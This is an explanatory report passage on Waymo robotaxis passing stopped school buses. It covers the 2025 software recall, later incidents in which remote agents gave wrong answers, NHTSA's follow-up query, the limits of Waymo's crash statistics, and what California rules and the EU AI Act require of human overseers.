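In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on. The software had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, some cars calculated that they were blocking the school bus and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. It finished installing a correction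 on 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The January incident happened eight weeks after that correction. According to the NTSB, the car stopped and moved again only after the agent answered. This sequence suggests a human error that the correction was not designed to prevent. The software may also have contributed, since it needed help interpreting a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, and then acted on the wrong answer.

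More incidents followed, including one on 25 March that the NTSB is also investigating, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's total is not public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

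The query could cover wrong answers from agents as well as software faults, but NHTSA hasn't said how many incidents involved an agent. The remedy depends on that proportion, because retraining can reduce agents' mistakes, such as misreading a bus, but errors the car makes without requesting help have to be fixed by correcting its predictions.

### What the crash record covers

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about the whole system, including its agents, and one wrong answer doesn't overturn it. But the figure counts only crashes, so it leaves out every time a car passed a school bus without hitting anyone. It also can't show whether the agents made the cars safer, because it doesn't compare driving with and without them.

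The evidence on school buses is thinner. Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Education Week (2026), said that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that they commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as people do. Settling the question would require counting violations per encounter for Waymo's cars and human drivers, using the same cameras. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in the Austin incident, but that doesn't settle the question either.

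### What the law asks of overseers

The Senate report found no US federal standards for remote assistance. California has had rules for testing driverless cars since April 2018, and Zoox told Markey that its training follows one of them, section 227.38(f). That section requires a company to run a training programme for its remote operators and certify that each has had enough training to do the job safely and holds the right class of driving licence. An early Waymo application to test driverless cars in the state included training certifications for its remote agents.

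California's 2018 rules define a remote operator as someone who engages and monitors the vehicle. This definition does not fit well for agents who see a car only when it sends them a question. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed new rules that treat remote drivers and remote assistants separately. California's testing rules did not apply to the Austin exchange, because the car was in Texas.

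The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about what overseers must be able to understand. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

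Neither Article 14 nor California's 2018 rule specifies a test of whether an overseer understands the system. A company that relied on agents' own confidence could be badly misled. Hospital staff who worked with a patrol robot, for example, gained confidence faster than knowledge.

The Act originally applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists, such as managing critical infrastructure, from August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Cars have their own EU approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, but the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles.
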